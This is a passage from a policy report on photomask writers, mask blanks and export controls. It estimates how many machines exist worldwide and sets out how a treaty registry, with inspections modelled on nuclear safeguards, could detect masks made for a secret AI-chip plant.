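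| Photronics | merchant | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, China, Europe | mostly DUV |
| Qingyi, Longtu and other Chinese merchants | merchant | China | no |

The evidence for the last column is uneven. Intel describes its own EUV work in detail. Trojer and colleagues name Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC as the leading-edge manufacturers that depend on fast mask writing, but this doesn't establish who writes the masks. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix have made EUV chips for years and run their own large mask shops. Micron started EUV production later, and its mask shop in Boise, Idaho, very likely supports that production, though Micron may also buy some masks.

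SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, runs its own mask shop in Shanghai. SMIC has no EUV scanners, so it has no use for EUV masks in production. But its 7 nm-class chips need fine DUV masks, so either SMIC has at least one electron-beam writer good enough to make them, or another shop makes them for SMIC.

Chinese merchant mask makers are well behind. Companies such as Shenzhen Qingyi and Longtu mainly make masks for mature chips, and do much of this work with laser writers. Foreign companies also own mask shops in China. Photronics and DNP share a plant in Xiamen, and Tekscend has one in Shanghai. Both plants make DUV masks. A registry sorted by the owner's nationality would list them under the United States and Japan, which would be misleading if the Chinese government took them over.

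Tekscend was formerly Toppan Photomask, and Toppan had bought the business that DuPont once ran. Its Dresden plant, a joint venture with the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries, installed the first multi-beam writer in Europe in November 2024, according to Tekscend Photomask (2024). Austria-based IMS had begun selling production machines eight years earlier. Before the Dresden installation, every multi-beam writer must have been in Asia or North America, apart from any test machines at IMS itself. The Dresden machine is an MBMW-100 Flex. Tekscend expects it to take 7 to 12 hours for complex designs, while IMS quotes 3 to 5, and Tekscend's figure is safer for estimating output because it comes from the customer.

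Tekscend Photomask (2025) describes itself as the only mask maker with plants in Europe, the United States and Asia, but Photronics has also listed plants in all three, including some in Wales and Germany. Tekscend's press release also covers a Mycronic laser writer for its plant in Corbeil, France, and mentions that the company is replacing machines at the end of their lives. A registry would need to record where the old machines go, since they could be scrapped, used for spare parts or sold to a buyer who wants to avoid attention.

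### How many masks the industry makes

The only broad counts of masks come from the eBeam Initiative's surveys. Of the 599,536 masks in the 2019 survey, 2,789 were EUV masks, or fewer than one in 200, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The following year, ten makers reported 558,834 masks. This 7 percent drop is weak evidence of a decline because one fewer company took part, and the average per company rose slightly, from about 54,500 to about 55,900.

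Both numbers leave out every mask maker that did not answer the survey. The survey was anonymous, so it is unclear whether any Chinese shop took part. The numbers also combine masks that are very easy to make with ones that are very hard. The count of EUV masks is especially out of date because chipmakers had barely begun volume production with EUV in 2019.

The Initiative's more recent surveys collect opinions, so they don't replace the old counts. In 2025, people from 51 companies took part, and 88 percent of those who answered expected purchases of multi-beam writers to increase over the next three years, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market*. They also ranked mask writing as the top priority for investment at the leading edge in 2026. The trade association SEMI forecast that mask revenue would grow 5 percent in 2025.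 Revenue can rise because masks become more expensive, so that forecast is a poor guide to the number of masks.

### Estimating the number of writers

We can estimate the number of writers by dividing a year's mask output by what one machine can make. VSB machines wrote 30 percent of the masks in the 2019 survey, or about 180,000. At 811 masks a year per machine, the surveyed companies would have needed about 220 VSB writers. That figure assumes that each machine writes for 80 percent of the year. Mask shops probably don't run them that hard, because they have to keep some machines free to deliver masks quickly. At 60 percent, they would have needed about 300.

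Most of the remaining 420,000 masks must have come from laser writers. If we assume that a laser writer takes two to four hours per mask, the companies had between 120 and 240 laser writers.

The same method is much less reliable for multi-beam writers, because nobody has published a recent count of the masks they write. If the world still makes about 600,000 masks a year, 5 to 15 percent of them now go through multi-beam machines, and each machine writes 400 to 800 masks a year, then there are about 40 to 225 machines. The range is wide because the 5 to 15 percent share is a guess.

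Dividing sales by price offers a partial check. Two market-research companies have published sales estimates, but both deserve caution because the companies disclose little about their methods. QYResearch's *Multi-beam Mask Writer* put sales of multi-beam writers at $960 million in 2024. Global Info Research's *Global Electron Beam Lithography Equipment and Mask Writers Market 2025* puts sales of all electron-beam lithography equipment at $1,806 million in 2025 and attributes 72 percent of that, or about $1,300 million, to multi-beam machines. The second multi-beam figure is more than a third higher than the first, although real growth between the two years may account for some of the difference.

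Makers don't publish prices for multi-beam writers, but at an assumed $40–80 million each, the two estimates imply sales of 12 to 33 machines a year. IMS started with a few production machines in 2016. If sales grew steadily from there to 12 to 33 a year in 2025, the industry has bought 65 to 180 machines in total.

Intel's accounts give some reason for caution about the higher figure. Outside investors own 32 percent of IMS, and their share of its losses was $37 million in 2024 and $28 million in 2025, so IMS as a whole lost about $116 million and then $88 million. Losses like these would be surprising for the leading seller in a market worth more than a billion dollars a year, although heavy spending on new models and charges from Intel's accounting that are unrelated to sales could have contributed.

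Global Info Research's figure of about 248 machines sold in 2025 overstates sales of mask writers because it includes machines that write directly onto wafers, many of which go to universities and small laboratories. Excluding multi-beam machines, buyers spent about $500 million on more than 200 machines, or a little over $2 million each. A VSB mask writer costs many times that, so most of the 248 must be laboratory tools. If all of the $500 million had gone to VSB mask writers at an assumed $20–40 million each, makers would have sold 13 to 25. Fifteen years of sales at that rate would give a fleet of 190 to 380.

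| Type of writer | Estimate from mask output | Estimate from sales |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam | 40–225 | 65–180 |
| VSB, all models | 220–300 (in 2019) | 190–380 |
| Laser | 120–240 (in 2019) | no estimate |

The two estimates for VSB writers agree more closely than the data justify, since both depend on assumed numbers. The machines that matter for a treaty are the multi-beam writers and the VSB writers of roughly the EBM-9000's class or better. If a third to a half of all VSB writers meet that standard, there are about 75 to 150 of them. Adding 65 to 180 multi-beam writers gives a total of roughly 140 to 330. NuFlare, IMS and JEOL could quickly replace this estimate with an exact count, and a treaty should require them to do so before anyone drafts the registry.

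Registering every VSB and multi-beam writer, regardless of age, would be safer than keeping a shorter list. The registry would hold roughly 285 to 480 machines, and the treaty would not need to define which old models are too weak to matter.

### Scanners, for comparison

There are certainly thousands of DUV machines worldwide, though no public source gives an exact total. ASML sold 449 lithography machines in 2023, 418 in 2024 and about 330 in 2025, including refurbished ones. Demand for several kinds of DUV machine fell in 2025 while EUV sales grew, according to TechInsights' *Scanner & Stepper shipments growth continues into 2026* (2026). Nikon and Canon also sell scanners, and chip plants often keep DUV machines for 20 years or more.

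EUV scanners would be much easier to register. ASML's yearly sales add up to about 300 machines from 2018 to 2025, and nearly all went to TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron. ASML knows where it installed each one. A registry of EUV scanners would be about as short as a registry of advanced mask writers, and easier to check because it would only have to match one maker's records. Counting mask writers would only be a backup safeguard against a secret EUV plant.

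Plants that use DUV light are a different matter, especially in China. China reportedly has about 1,400 ASML DUV systems and about 350 advanced immersion machines, which are DUV scanners that hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. The 1,400 figure includes machines that cannot print the fine layers of an AI chip, and it leaves out scanners from Nikon, Canon and Chinese manufacturers. The 350 figure is closer to what a treaty would need, but it depends on which models count as advanced. A count that starts at ASML's NXT:2000i, introduced in 2018, leaves out the older NXT:1980i, which can also print 7 nm-class layers with enough patterning steps. Neither figure is a declared inventory, so both should be treated as approximate.

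No comparable figure exists for mask writers in China, but a rough calculation suggests that an advanced chip industry would need few of them. If Chinese companies introduced 20 new 7 nm-class designs a year, each with 78 to 95 masks, two or three VSB writers could make all the masks, not counting revised versions. The actual number of writers is probably higher, because shops want spare machines and masks for less advanced chips also need electron-beam writers. Even so, inspectors would be looking for a hidden writer among a few dozen in the country, compared with at least 350 immersion scanners.

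Registering mask writers also has a drawback, because a state could hide one writer more easily than the dozens of scanners that a large plant needs. Foreign makers' records may be weakest for the machines already in China, especially those that have been resold.

### The suppliers of blanks

Fewer companies make mask blanks than run mask shops, and almost all EUV blanks come from two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC. Hoya has long been the larger of the two and makes EUV blanks in Japan and Singapore. AGC, formerly Asahi Glass, makes them in Japan. Shin-Etsu Chemical, also Japanese, is a major supplier of DUV blanks. S&S Tech of South Korea sells DUV blanks and has been developing EUV ones.

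The supply of equipment for making EUV blanks is also concentrated. To make a blank, the supplier deposits about 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each a few nanometres thick, and a single buried particle can ruin the plate. The American company Veeco sells the ion-beam machines that deposit these layers. A new supplier would have to obtain or develop such a machine, then spend years reducing defects. A state might accept more defects than a commercial buyer, because engineers can sometimes shift the pattern so that a flaw sits harmlessly under the absorbing film.

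Mask makers use few enough EUV blanks to track. If the 2,789 EUV masks in the 2019 survey were all good ones, and 74 percent of attempts succeeded, mask makers used about 3,800 blanks that year. The number must be several times higher today, but even tens of thousands a year from two main suppliers would be manageable to track.

DUV blanks are harder to track. Mask shops used hundreds of thousands of them in 2019, from several suppliers, and most went into masks for ordinary chips. The better grades, with phase-shifting films and very flat surfaces, form a smaller market. A secret 7 nm plant without an EUV scanner would need only about a hundred of these for one chip design, plus spares for failed plates, which would hardly be noticeable in any supplier's sales.

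## Which export controls already cover mask writers, blanks and masks?

Companies in Japan, Austria and the United States already need a government licence to sell almost any modern electron-beam mask writer to China. The three governments share one definition of a mask writer, which a treaty could use. Their rules also cover EUV blanks, EUV masks and the machines that inspect them. But these rules require a licence only when a machine is exported, so licensing records leave out many of the writers a registry would need to list.

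### One shared definition

The definition comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that keeps a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The members, which include Russia but not China, change the list by consensus, and each enforces it through its own laws.

US law controls mask writers under entry 3B001.f.3. The wording appears in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports. The entry covers equipment "specially designed" for mask making that draws with a deflected, focused beam of electrons, ions or laser light and meets one of two precision thresholds. Either the beam spot is smaller than 65 nm and placement errors are below 17 nm, or the machine can line up a second layer on the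 mask with an error below 23 nm. Each error is the average plus three standard deviations, so nearly every feature falls within it.

The heading of 3B001 also covers "specially designed" components and accessories. A spare blanking chip for a multi-beam writer would therefore need a licence, as the writer does, but a cathode that also fits ordinary microscopes might not need one.

### Which writers fall inside it

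Governments don't publish lists of the models that meet the definition. The table is an inference from what the makers say about their machines.

| Writer | Inside 3B001.f.3? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NuFlare MBM series, IMS MBMW series | yes | beams about 20 nm wide or narrower, placement errors of a few nanometres |
| NuFlare EBM-9000 and EBM-9500 | almost certainly | placement far better than 17 nm |
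| NuFlare EBM-6000, newer JEOL VSB writers | probably | built for chip generations that already needed this precision |
| Mycronic SLX and other laser writers for chip masks | some, possibly | spot too wide, but overlay may be good enough |
| Mycronic Prexision | almost certainly not | built for the coarse patterns of display screens |

The newest machines pass easily, with placement errors as small as a fifteenth of the limit. VSB writers fit the wording less clearly because they have no single spot size, and some of their shapes are much wider than 65 nm. A maker could argue that such a machine fails the first test, but its smallest shapes are well under 65 nm, and the overlay test would probably cover it anyway.

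It is unclear whether the controls cover laser writers. Lenses can't focus light to a spot much narrower than half its wavelength, so a machine that uses light of about 250 nm can't produce a spot close to 65 nm. It could still be covered if its overlay is accurate enough, which matters for the second step on phase-shift masks.

Loose thresholds would be useful in a registry because they cover VSB writers several generations old, including those that could make masks for a secret 7 nm plant. A treaty could adopt the Wassenaar wording almost unchanged, then name the laser writer models it should also cover and any older VSB writers that fall below the thresholds.

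### Masks, blanks and the tools around them

The US list has separate entries for the other things a mask shop needs.

| Entry | What it covers | Where exports need a US licence |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.g | masks for chips in entry 3A001 | most countries outside a group of allies |
| 3B001.h | multi-layer masks with a phase-shift layer, for light under 245 nm | most countries outside a group of allies |
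| 3B001.j | EUV blanks with molybdenum and silicon mirrors | most countries outside a group of allies |
| 3B001.k | machines that deposit those mirror layers | Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China |
| 3B001.l and m | EUV pellicles and the machines that make them | Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China |
| 3B001.q | other EUV masks for chips | worldwide, with an exception for countries that have similar controls |
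| 3B002.c | inspection machines for EUV blanks and masks | Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China |

These entries cover EUV thoroughly but DUV poorly. Entry 3B001.g applies to masks for chips listed in 3A001, which are mostly specialised and military-grade parts. The United States lists high-performance AI chips separately, in 3A090. A plain DUV mask for an AI chip would therefore usually fall outside 3B001.g, and outside 3B001.h too because it has no phase-shift layer. The phase-shift masks in the same set would need licences. DUV blanks have no entry of their own in 3B001 and face much lighter controls.

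That suits the US rules, which are meant to keep China from moving to EUV, but it suits a treaty less well because a secret plant would most likely use DUV scanners.

The list also covers equipment for printing chips without an ordinary mask. Entry 3B001.f.4 applies to electron-beam machines that write directly on wafers, if the beam is no wider than 15 nm or the overlay error is below 27 nm. Other entries cover nanoimprint machines and their templates.

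### What governments have added since 2023

The new US rules changed little for mask writers because the Wassenaar entry already covered them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) kept the mask-writer entry in the group that needs a licence for most destinations. It also added equipment for making EUV blanks and pellicles, but required licences for that equipment only for exports to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The agency acknowledged that Wassenaar had not yet adopted the new items and said it was acting ahead of a multilateral agreement. Its list ended at 3B001.p in that rule, but by December 2024 it also included 3B001.q, which covers EUV masks.

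The December 2024 rule created two further entries, 3B993 and 3B994, which deal mainly with equipment that processes or measures wafers and do not appear to add any mask writers. The lithography part of 3B993 covers DUV scanners that narrowly miss the overlay limit in 3B001. Less precise mask-making equipment stays in an older, weaker entry, 3B991.

Another part of the 2023 rule could affect a Chinese company that tried to build its own mask writer. It requires a licence for US items on the control list that would help to develop or produce certain chipmaking equipment in China. The equipment includes everything in 3B001 except masks and EUV blanks, so mask writers seem to be included. However, an explanatory note describes the equipment as "front-end", meaning it is used in the steps that turn a blank wafer into a finished one, and mask writers don't process wafers. A company unsure whether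 the rule applies would have to ask the agency.

Japan's rules matter more than US ones for NuFlare and JEOL. On 23 July 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 more categories of chipmaking equipment. Several concern masks, including EUV pellicles, machines that inspect EUV masks and blanks, and equipment that deposits the mirror layers on EUV blanks. The 23 categories don't include mask writers, which Japan already controlled through the Wassenaar list. Since then, Japan has mostly added other technology, such as microscopes for copying chip designs and parts for quantum computers.

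IMS sells from Austria, so EU export controls apply. The EU's list of dual-use goods reproduces the Wassenaar entry under the same code, and the Austrian economy ministry decides on licences. In 2025 the EU added more chipmaking items to the list, including EUV masks and pellicles. Selling a mask writer to China, Taiwan or South Korea requires a specific licence. Sales to the United States and Japan can use a general EU authorisation, so the exporter doesn't have to apply for each machine. Sales within the EU need no licence, so IMS would not have needed one for the writer it delivered to Dresden in 2024.

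In December 2024 the United States claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made tools that depend on US technology, but it exempted exports from a list of countries that includes Japan and Austria. The Japanese and Austrian governments therefore still decide whether most advanced mask writers can go to China.

### How the MATCH Act would change this

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), or S.4281, would give allied countries that make chip equipment 150 days to match American export controls. The US government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department would have to claim jurisdiction over equipment from any country that had not complied. Senator Pete Ricketts and three colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in April.

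The bill would extend that jurisdiction to foreign equipment with any US content, and to equipment containing chips presumably designed or made with US technology. NuFlare's writers use graphics processors to correct for resist heating, so the bill would almost certainly cover them. IMS machines also contain many electronic components.

S.4281 covers equipment that meets a general test or is on a minimum list. Equipment meets the test if China and the other "countries of concern" cannot make enough comparable equipment to meet 75 percent of their own demand. The minimum list includes all chipmaking equipment, materials and software that already needs a licence for export to those countries, plus every DUV immersion scanner and most of 3B993. Mask writers are on the list because they already need a licence, so they would stay covered even if a Chinese company began making good ones. EUV blanks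 are probably on the list too, as materials.

Representative Michael Baumgartner proposed narrower versions in the House. His April text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), lists all of 3B001 and 3B002 and keeps equipment that already faces a presumption of denial. In June he proposed adding the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) to the annual defence bill. It drops the broader category and keeps the listed entries. Both texts cover mask writers through 3B001.f.3.

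| | S.4281 | House texts |
|---|---|---|
| How mask writers come in | they already need a licence | 3B001 by name |
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Export applications | policy of denial | presumption of denial |
| Servicing | licence required, with a policy of denial | licence required |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

All three versions use the same broad definition of servicing, which includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, remote diagnosis, training and sharing good maintenance practice. A ban on all of these would hurt mask shops, because mask writers need regular calibration and replacement parts.

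The versions differ in wording that matters for foreign mask shops in China. S.4281 exempts exports to an existing "fabrication facility" that a company from outside the countries of concern owns and runs. The House texts use "manufacturing facility" instead. The plants that Photronics and DNP share in Xiamen and that Tekscend runs in Shanghai would clearly fit the House wording, but it's less clear that they are fabrication facilities, because they make masks and not chips.

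The Senate's defence bill already contained the MATCH Act in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had commented on technical points but had not endorsed the act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed people close to the talks, reported that by early December House and Senate leaders had approved adding it to the final defence package and the last senator whose consent they needed had agreed. Congress had not released the final text or voted on it, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

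The final version probably resembles the House texts more than S.4281. Eastland reported that toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines, whereas an earlier draft would have banned such servicing. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that allies would have eight months to comply, which matches the 240 days in the House texts.

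### Why licences don't add up to a registry

An export licence permits one transaction. A government grants or refuses it after checking who is buying the machine and for what purpose. A registry has to show where every machine is now, regardless of who owns it or how it got there. Licence records may not show this, because the exporter might never ship the machine, or the buyer might resell it years later.

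Many mask writers are never exported, so export records don't cover them. NuFlare can sell to DNP or Tekscend inside Japan, and Applied Materials can sell laser writers to Intel inside the United States. A treaty would most need to know about writers built in China for Chinese mask shops, and these would not appear in any country's export records. Older records may also be gone, since US exporters generally have to keep them for only five years and a mask writer can run for much longer.

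Licensing gives some control after delivery. A commenter on the 2022 US rules warned that Chinese chipmakers might resell equipment to military suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that transfers inside China already need authorisation, that exporters usually have staff on site, and that some licences require a Chinese import certificate. These measures can catch a transfer, but they don't count the equipment in place. Outside analysts still have to estimate how many DUV machines Chinese chip plants have. Governments may know more, but they hold the information in separate confidential files.

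The MATCH Act (S.4281) would create something like a registry, because it would require US agencies to send Congress annual lists of covered equipment and facilities. The equipment list would describe types of machine and would not need to give serial numbers or locations. The facilities list would cover plants with Chinese or other adversary owners, along with some of their partners, so it would leave out Intel's mask shops in California and Oregon and TSMC's in Taiwan. A treaty that asked China to declare its mask writers would have to ask the same of the supplier countries and their allies.

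Licensing files would still help to start a registry. Japan and Austria have licensed sales to Taiwan, South Korea and China, so their files should list many of the machines outside the supplier countries. NuFlare, IMS and JEOL could add domestic sales and older deliveries from their own records. Inspectors could then check each member's declarations against the combined list.

Tight controls on servicing could make a registry harder to check. The maker's engineers are often the only outsiders who see a writer after delivery, and the US agency counts staff on site as a safeguard. If engineers stopped visiting Chinese mask shops, NuFlare and IMS would lose track of which machines still worked and where they were. Hindustan Times cites a pseudonymous lithography specialist who expects a ban on servicing ASML scanners to push them towards a Chinese toolmaker, which could hire ASML's local staff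 and take the machines apart. The same could happen to mask writers. A treaty would do better to allow servicing and require the engineers to report each machine they worked on.

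## What would a mask registry record, and how could inspectors check it?

A mask registry could list the mask-writing machines, the shops that house them, and the individual plates that pass through those shops. Listing the machines would take little work and would reveal if one went missing. Listing the plates would take far more work, but only a plate registry could reveal that a declared shop had made masks for a secret chip plant.

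Treaty proposals have not worked out a design for a mask registry. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and three include inspections of chip plants, but the paper's tables have no entry for masks. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret plants cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. They expect this to change as dangerous AI takes less computing power, and say that tracking chipmaking equipment would then strengthen the controls. The design below is therefore an inference. Most of its methods come from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews nuclear inspections in detail.

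### Machines, sites and plates

| Level | What members declare | What it could expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | maker, model, serial number, site, owner, service history | a missing or undeclared writer | a yearly check of a few hundred machines |
| Sites | location, floor plan, equipment, staff access | hidden rooms and extra machines | inspectors inside commercial plants |
| Plates | number, blank maker, mask shop, destination, disposal | masks made in a declared shop for a secret plant | hundreds of thousands of entries a year, and exposure of customers' orders |

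The machine list would cover every VSB and multi-beam writer, roughly 285 to 480 machines by the earlier estimate. Inspectors would compare owners' declarations with the makers' delivery records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes similar checks for AI chips in data centres, where officials or accredited auditors would read serial numbers on site and compare them with inventories and the numbers reported to the US government.

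Inspectors would have to see every writer, because a secret programme needs only one. If they checked a random half of the machines, they would have only a 50 percent chance of noticing that one was missing. Checking all of them is practical for a few hundred machines.

An owner could also move a serial number from one machine to another. Inspectors should therefore record the numbers on the main internal parts, such as the electron column and the blanking chip. They could also ask the shop to write a test plate and measure where the features landed, since each writer probably leaves its own pattern of tiny placement errors. Recalibration would also change that pattern, so a mismatch would justify questions but not prove a swap. When an owner scraps a writer, inspectors could watch the destruction or leave cameras running, as Baker suggests for chipmaking machines in general.

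Each mask shop would give inspectors its floor plan and a list of its equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses this approach at nuclear plants worldwide. Its inspectors measure rooms, compare them with the declared plan and sometimes use instruments that detect hidden rooms. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme next door to declared buildings, and the agency learned the value of looking beyond them. Many captive mask shops share a campus with chip plants full of similar clean rooms, so members should declare the whole campus.

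The effort needed to inspect mask shops looks modest compared with nuclear inspections. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker. Assuming there are 50 mask shops, monthly visits would come to 600 a year. A full stock count at a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days. If every mask shop needed a yearly count by ten inspectors for 14 days, the counts would take 7,000 inspector-days, or about 35 full-time inspectors.

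Watching a plant's gates would help much less with masks than with machines. Under two missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union kept monitors around the clock outside a few of each other's missile assembly plants. The monitors checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Similar monitors would notice a mask writer, which leaves in several large crates. But they could easily miss a mask set, because someone could carry the plates out a few at a time in a briefcase.

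Every blank meant for an electron-beam writer would carry a permanent registry number. Finished masks already carry a code so that scanners can identify them, but a shop adds that code only when it makes the mask. The blank maker would have to engrave the registry number in the glass before selling the blank. EUV blanks also have a natural identifier, because their mirror layers contain a few tiny defects in random places. Blank makers already map these defects, and a forger would have to reproduce them in the same positions.

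According to the 2019 survey, VSB writers made about 180,000 masks in a year, or about 500 a day. A database could easily handle that many entries, and most of the work would be checking them. Each recipient would separately confirm each delivery, so a shop that reported a false destination would need an accomplice there. This safeguard fails when a chipmaker runs its own mask shop, as SMIC does, because the same company sends the masks and confirms their arrival. Inspectors would have to count the masks in such a company's chip plants themselves.

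### Balancing the books on blanks

Nuclear inspectors compare the amount of material that a plant's records say it should have with the amount that is actually there. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". For a mask shop, the equivalent calculation is:

opening stock + blanks received − masks shipped − scrap − closing stock = 0

According to the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, the difference between recorded and measured stock should be zero for countable items, and any other result calls for investigation. Plants that handle powders and liquids always show some difference because measurements are imprecise. Mask plates are countable, so a shop could not attribute a missing one to imprecise measurement. Shops could also copy the reporting cycle in the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, with an initial report of stock, a report of each change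 and a periodic balance.

However, a zero doesn't prove that a shop is honest. Suppose a shop uses 2,000 blanks in a year and reports that 90 percent became good masks, but its true yield is 94 percent, the average for all masks in the 2019 survey.

| | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 250 | 250 |
| Blanks received | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Masks shipped to declared customers | 1,800 | 1,800 |
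| Scrap | 200 | 115 |
| Blanks used for a secret mask set | 0 | 85 |
| Closing stock | 250 | 250 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 |

The 85 diverted blanks yield about 80 good masks, enough for a 78-mask set for a 7 nm-class chip. The reported yield would not look suspicious, because fine masks fail more often than average ones and only the shop knows its true failure rate. A shop that used 10,000 blanks a year could hide the diversion even more easily, because the secret set would lower its reported yield by less than one percentage point.

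EUV masks would be even easier to hide as scrap, because more of them fail. At the 74 percent yield in the 2019 survey, making 15 good EUV masks takes about 20 blanks. A shop that used 500 EUV blanks a year could account for all 20 by reporting a yield of 71 percent instead of 74.

Requiring shops to keep every rejected plate until inspectors had counted it could narrow this gap. The shop in the example would then have to produce 200 rejects when it had only 115. It could engrave false numbers on 85 plates from outside the registry, but random checks would probably expose them. By a formula Baker gives for random sampling, checking five of the 200 plates gives inspectors a better than 90 percent chance of picking at least one fake. With 85 fakes among 1,000 rejects, they would need to check 26. To recognise a fake, they would have to compare each plate's number with the blank maker's records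 and its pattern with the job the shop claimed had failed.

Rejected plates carry customers' designs, so a shop would want to destroy them quickly. Under this rule it could store them in its own vault under the inspectors' seals, then destroy them in front of the inspectors after each count. The IAEA uses electronic seals that record every opening and closing, according to its glossary of inspection terms. Baker also suggests storing old AI chips until they are obsolete instead of supervising their destruction. That is less useful for masks, since a secret plant might still use an old design.

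The same rule would have to cover every other way a plate can drop out of the records, since shops also break plates, use some for calibration and strip others for reuse. Shops should keep broken plates in storage with their numbers, even in pieces. Chip plants also order duplicates of worn masks, and a plant that cooperated with a secret one could pass the duplicates to it, so inspectors would need to check chip plants' mask stores too. To have a 90 percent chance of noticing that 78 masks were missing from a store of 50,000, they would have to look for about 1,475 randomly chosen masks. That could take days, but it would not require opening any design files.

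The opening stock is the least reliable figure in the account, because a state could hide blanks before it files its first report. Nuclear inspectors caught a false first report from North Korea, which had processed more plutonium than it claimed. Plutonium production leaves traces that a laboratory can analyse, but storing unused glass plates does not, so inspectors would have to compare the first report with the blank makers' past sales.

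### What job logs and service visits can confirm

A mask writer's control computer keeps a log of its jobs, which the shop needs to trace faults. An inspector could expect the log to show when each job began and ended, the pattern file used, the plate written and the dose applied. The inspector could then compare these entries with the shop's account of blank plates, in which every shipped or scrapped mask should match a logged job and every job should match a plate.

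A dishonest shop could make its logs match its false accounts by recording the 85 secret jobs as failed jobs for real customers. On a VSB writer, the job durations might reveal this. Writing time depends on the number of shots, so a repeat of a customer's mask should take about as long as the first attempt. If dozens of supposed repeats had durations that matched no successful job, inspectors would have good reason to examine the rejected masks. This check would be weak on a multi-beam writer, whose writing time barely depends on the pattern.

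Surprise visits are more useful if the shop has to record its work before it knows whether inspectors will come. The IAEA has plant operators do this and calls the records "mailbox declarations". A mask shop could enter the blank number, a customer code and the destination before starting each job. Inspectors would then arrive unannounced and compare the plates in the writers with the entries.

At the survey average of 8.64 hours per mask, writing the 85 secret plates would take about 730 hours, or 8 percent of a year. If the shop wrote them one at a time, there would be about a 65 percent chance of at least one of 12 random visits happening while a secret plate was being written. This estimate holds only if the shop cannot swap plates while the inspectors are at the gate, and the inspectors would also have to be able to tell a false pattern from the declared one.

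Inspectors could also install their own sensors. The IAEA's glossary describes unattended systems that sign their data so that the agency can detect changes. Some automatically match the events an operator declares with those the sensors record. In a mask shop, a camera at each writer's loading port could count plates without capturing the pattern at a useful resolution. The shop and the inspectors might share some equipment, which the IAEA allows under agreed procedures. According to the glossary, a gap in surveillance does not prove that anyone has removed material. Inspectors settle the matter by measuring or counting again.

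An operator who controls the computer could delete entries, change its clock or restore an older copy of the log. The operator could also label secret work as calibration or run it in a maintenance mode that records less. If the machine signed each entry immediately and sent a copy to the inspectors, they could detect later changes. A signed entry could still have been false when the operator made it, so inspectors would also need to compare the log with plates and camera records.

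Engineers from NuFlare, IMS or JEOL could confirm a writer's serial number, its location and whether it still worked. They also know which parts they replaced and when. Wear on an electron source could easily show that a machine declared idle had been running all year, but it varies too much to reveal an extra 8 percent of use. Some of the engineers would be local staff whom a government could pressure, and their employers might hesitate to report a valuable customer.

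Inspectors could also check orders for spare parts. An order for mask writer parts to an address with no declared writer would be a strong lead. Shipping documents once contradicted Syria's claim to the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms. The documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor. Wasil and colleagues describe Blue Lantern, a US programme for arms exports, as a model for checking orders. Its officials check transactions before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

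### Recognising an AI chip without seeing the design

Inspectors mostly don't need to know what a mask prints to find a secret plant. If every fine mask has to go to a declared chip plant, a diverted set is a violation whether it is for an AI processor or a phone chip. The pattern matters when a treaty limits AI chips specifically, because a declared plant could make them under another name. Knowing the pattern would also help inspectors decide which mask sets to examine most closely.

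A blurred photograph of the plate would show the chip's outline without exposing its circuits. Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, close to the 858 that a standard scanner can print in one exposure, so one chip nearly fills the mask. However, large server processors and network chips can also fill a mask, and designers can split an AI processor into smaller chips and join them in one package. Inspectors could therefore use the outline to choose which masks to examine, but not to determine what a mask was for.

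The simplest way to learn more is to ask the designer for a declaration stating what the chip does, its computing performance, which plant will make it and how many masks it needs. Most of this would appear on a data sheet when the chip went on sale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that chipmakers such as TSMC can see a great deal of their customers' designs, so the chipmaker could sign the declaration too. It also suggests that investigators could infer a chip's performance by taking a finished one apart. Inspectors could take chips from a declared plant and compare them with the declarations. These checks are weakest when the designer, the mask shop and the plant all answer to the same government. Even then, Baker argues, mandatory reports are useful because they force a cheating state to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove.

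Designers could also deposit a cryptographic hash of the layout, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. The same file always gives the same string, any change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The designer would add a secret random number to the file before hashing it, so that a rival with a stolen copy could not confirm that it was genuine. If inspectors later challenged a declaration, the designer would have to produce the file and the number, and the inspectors would recalculate the string and compare it with the deposited one.

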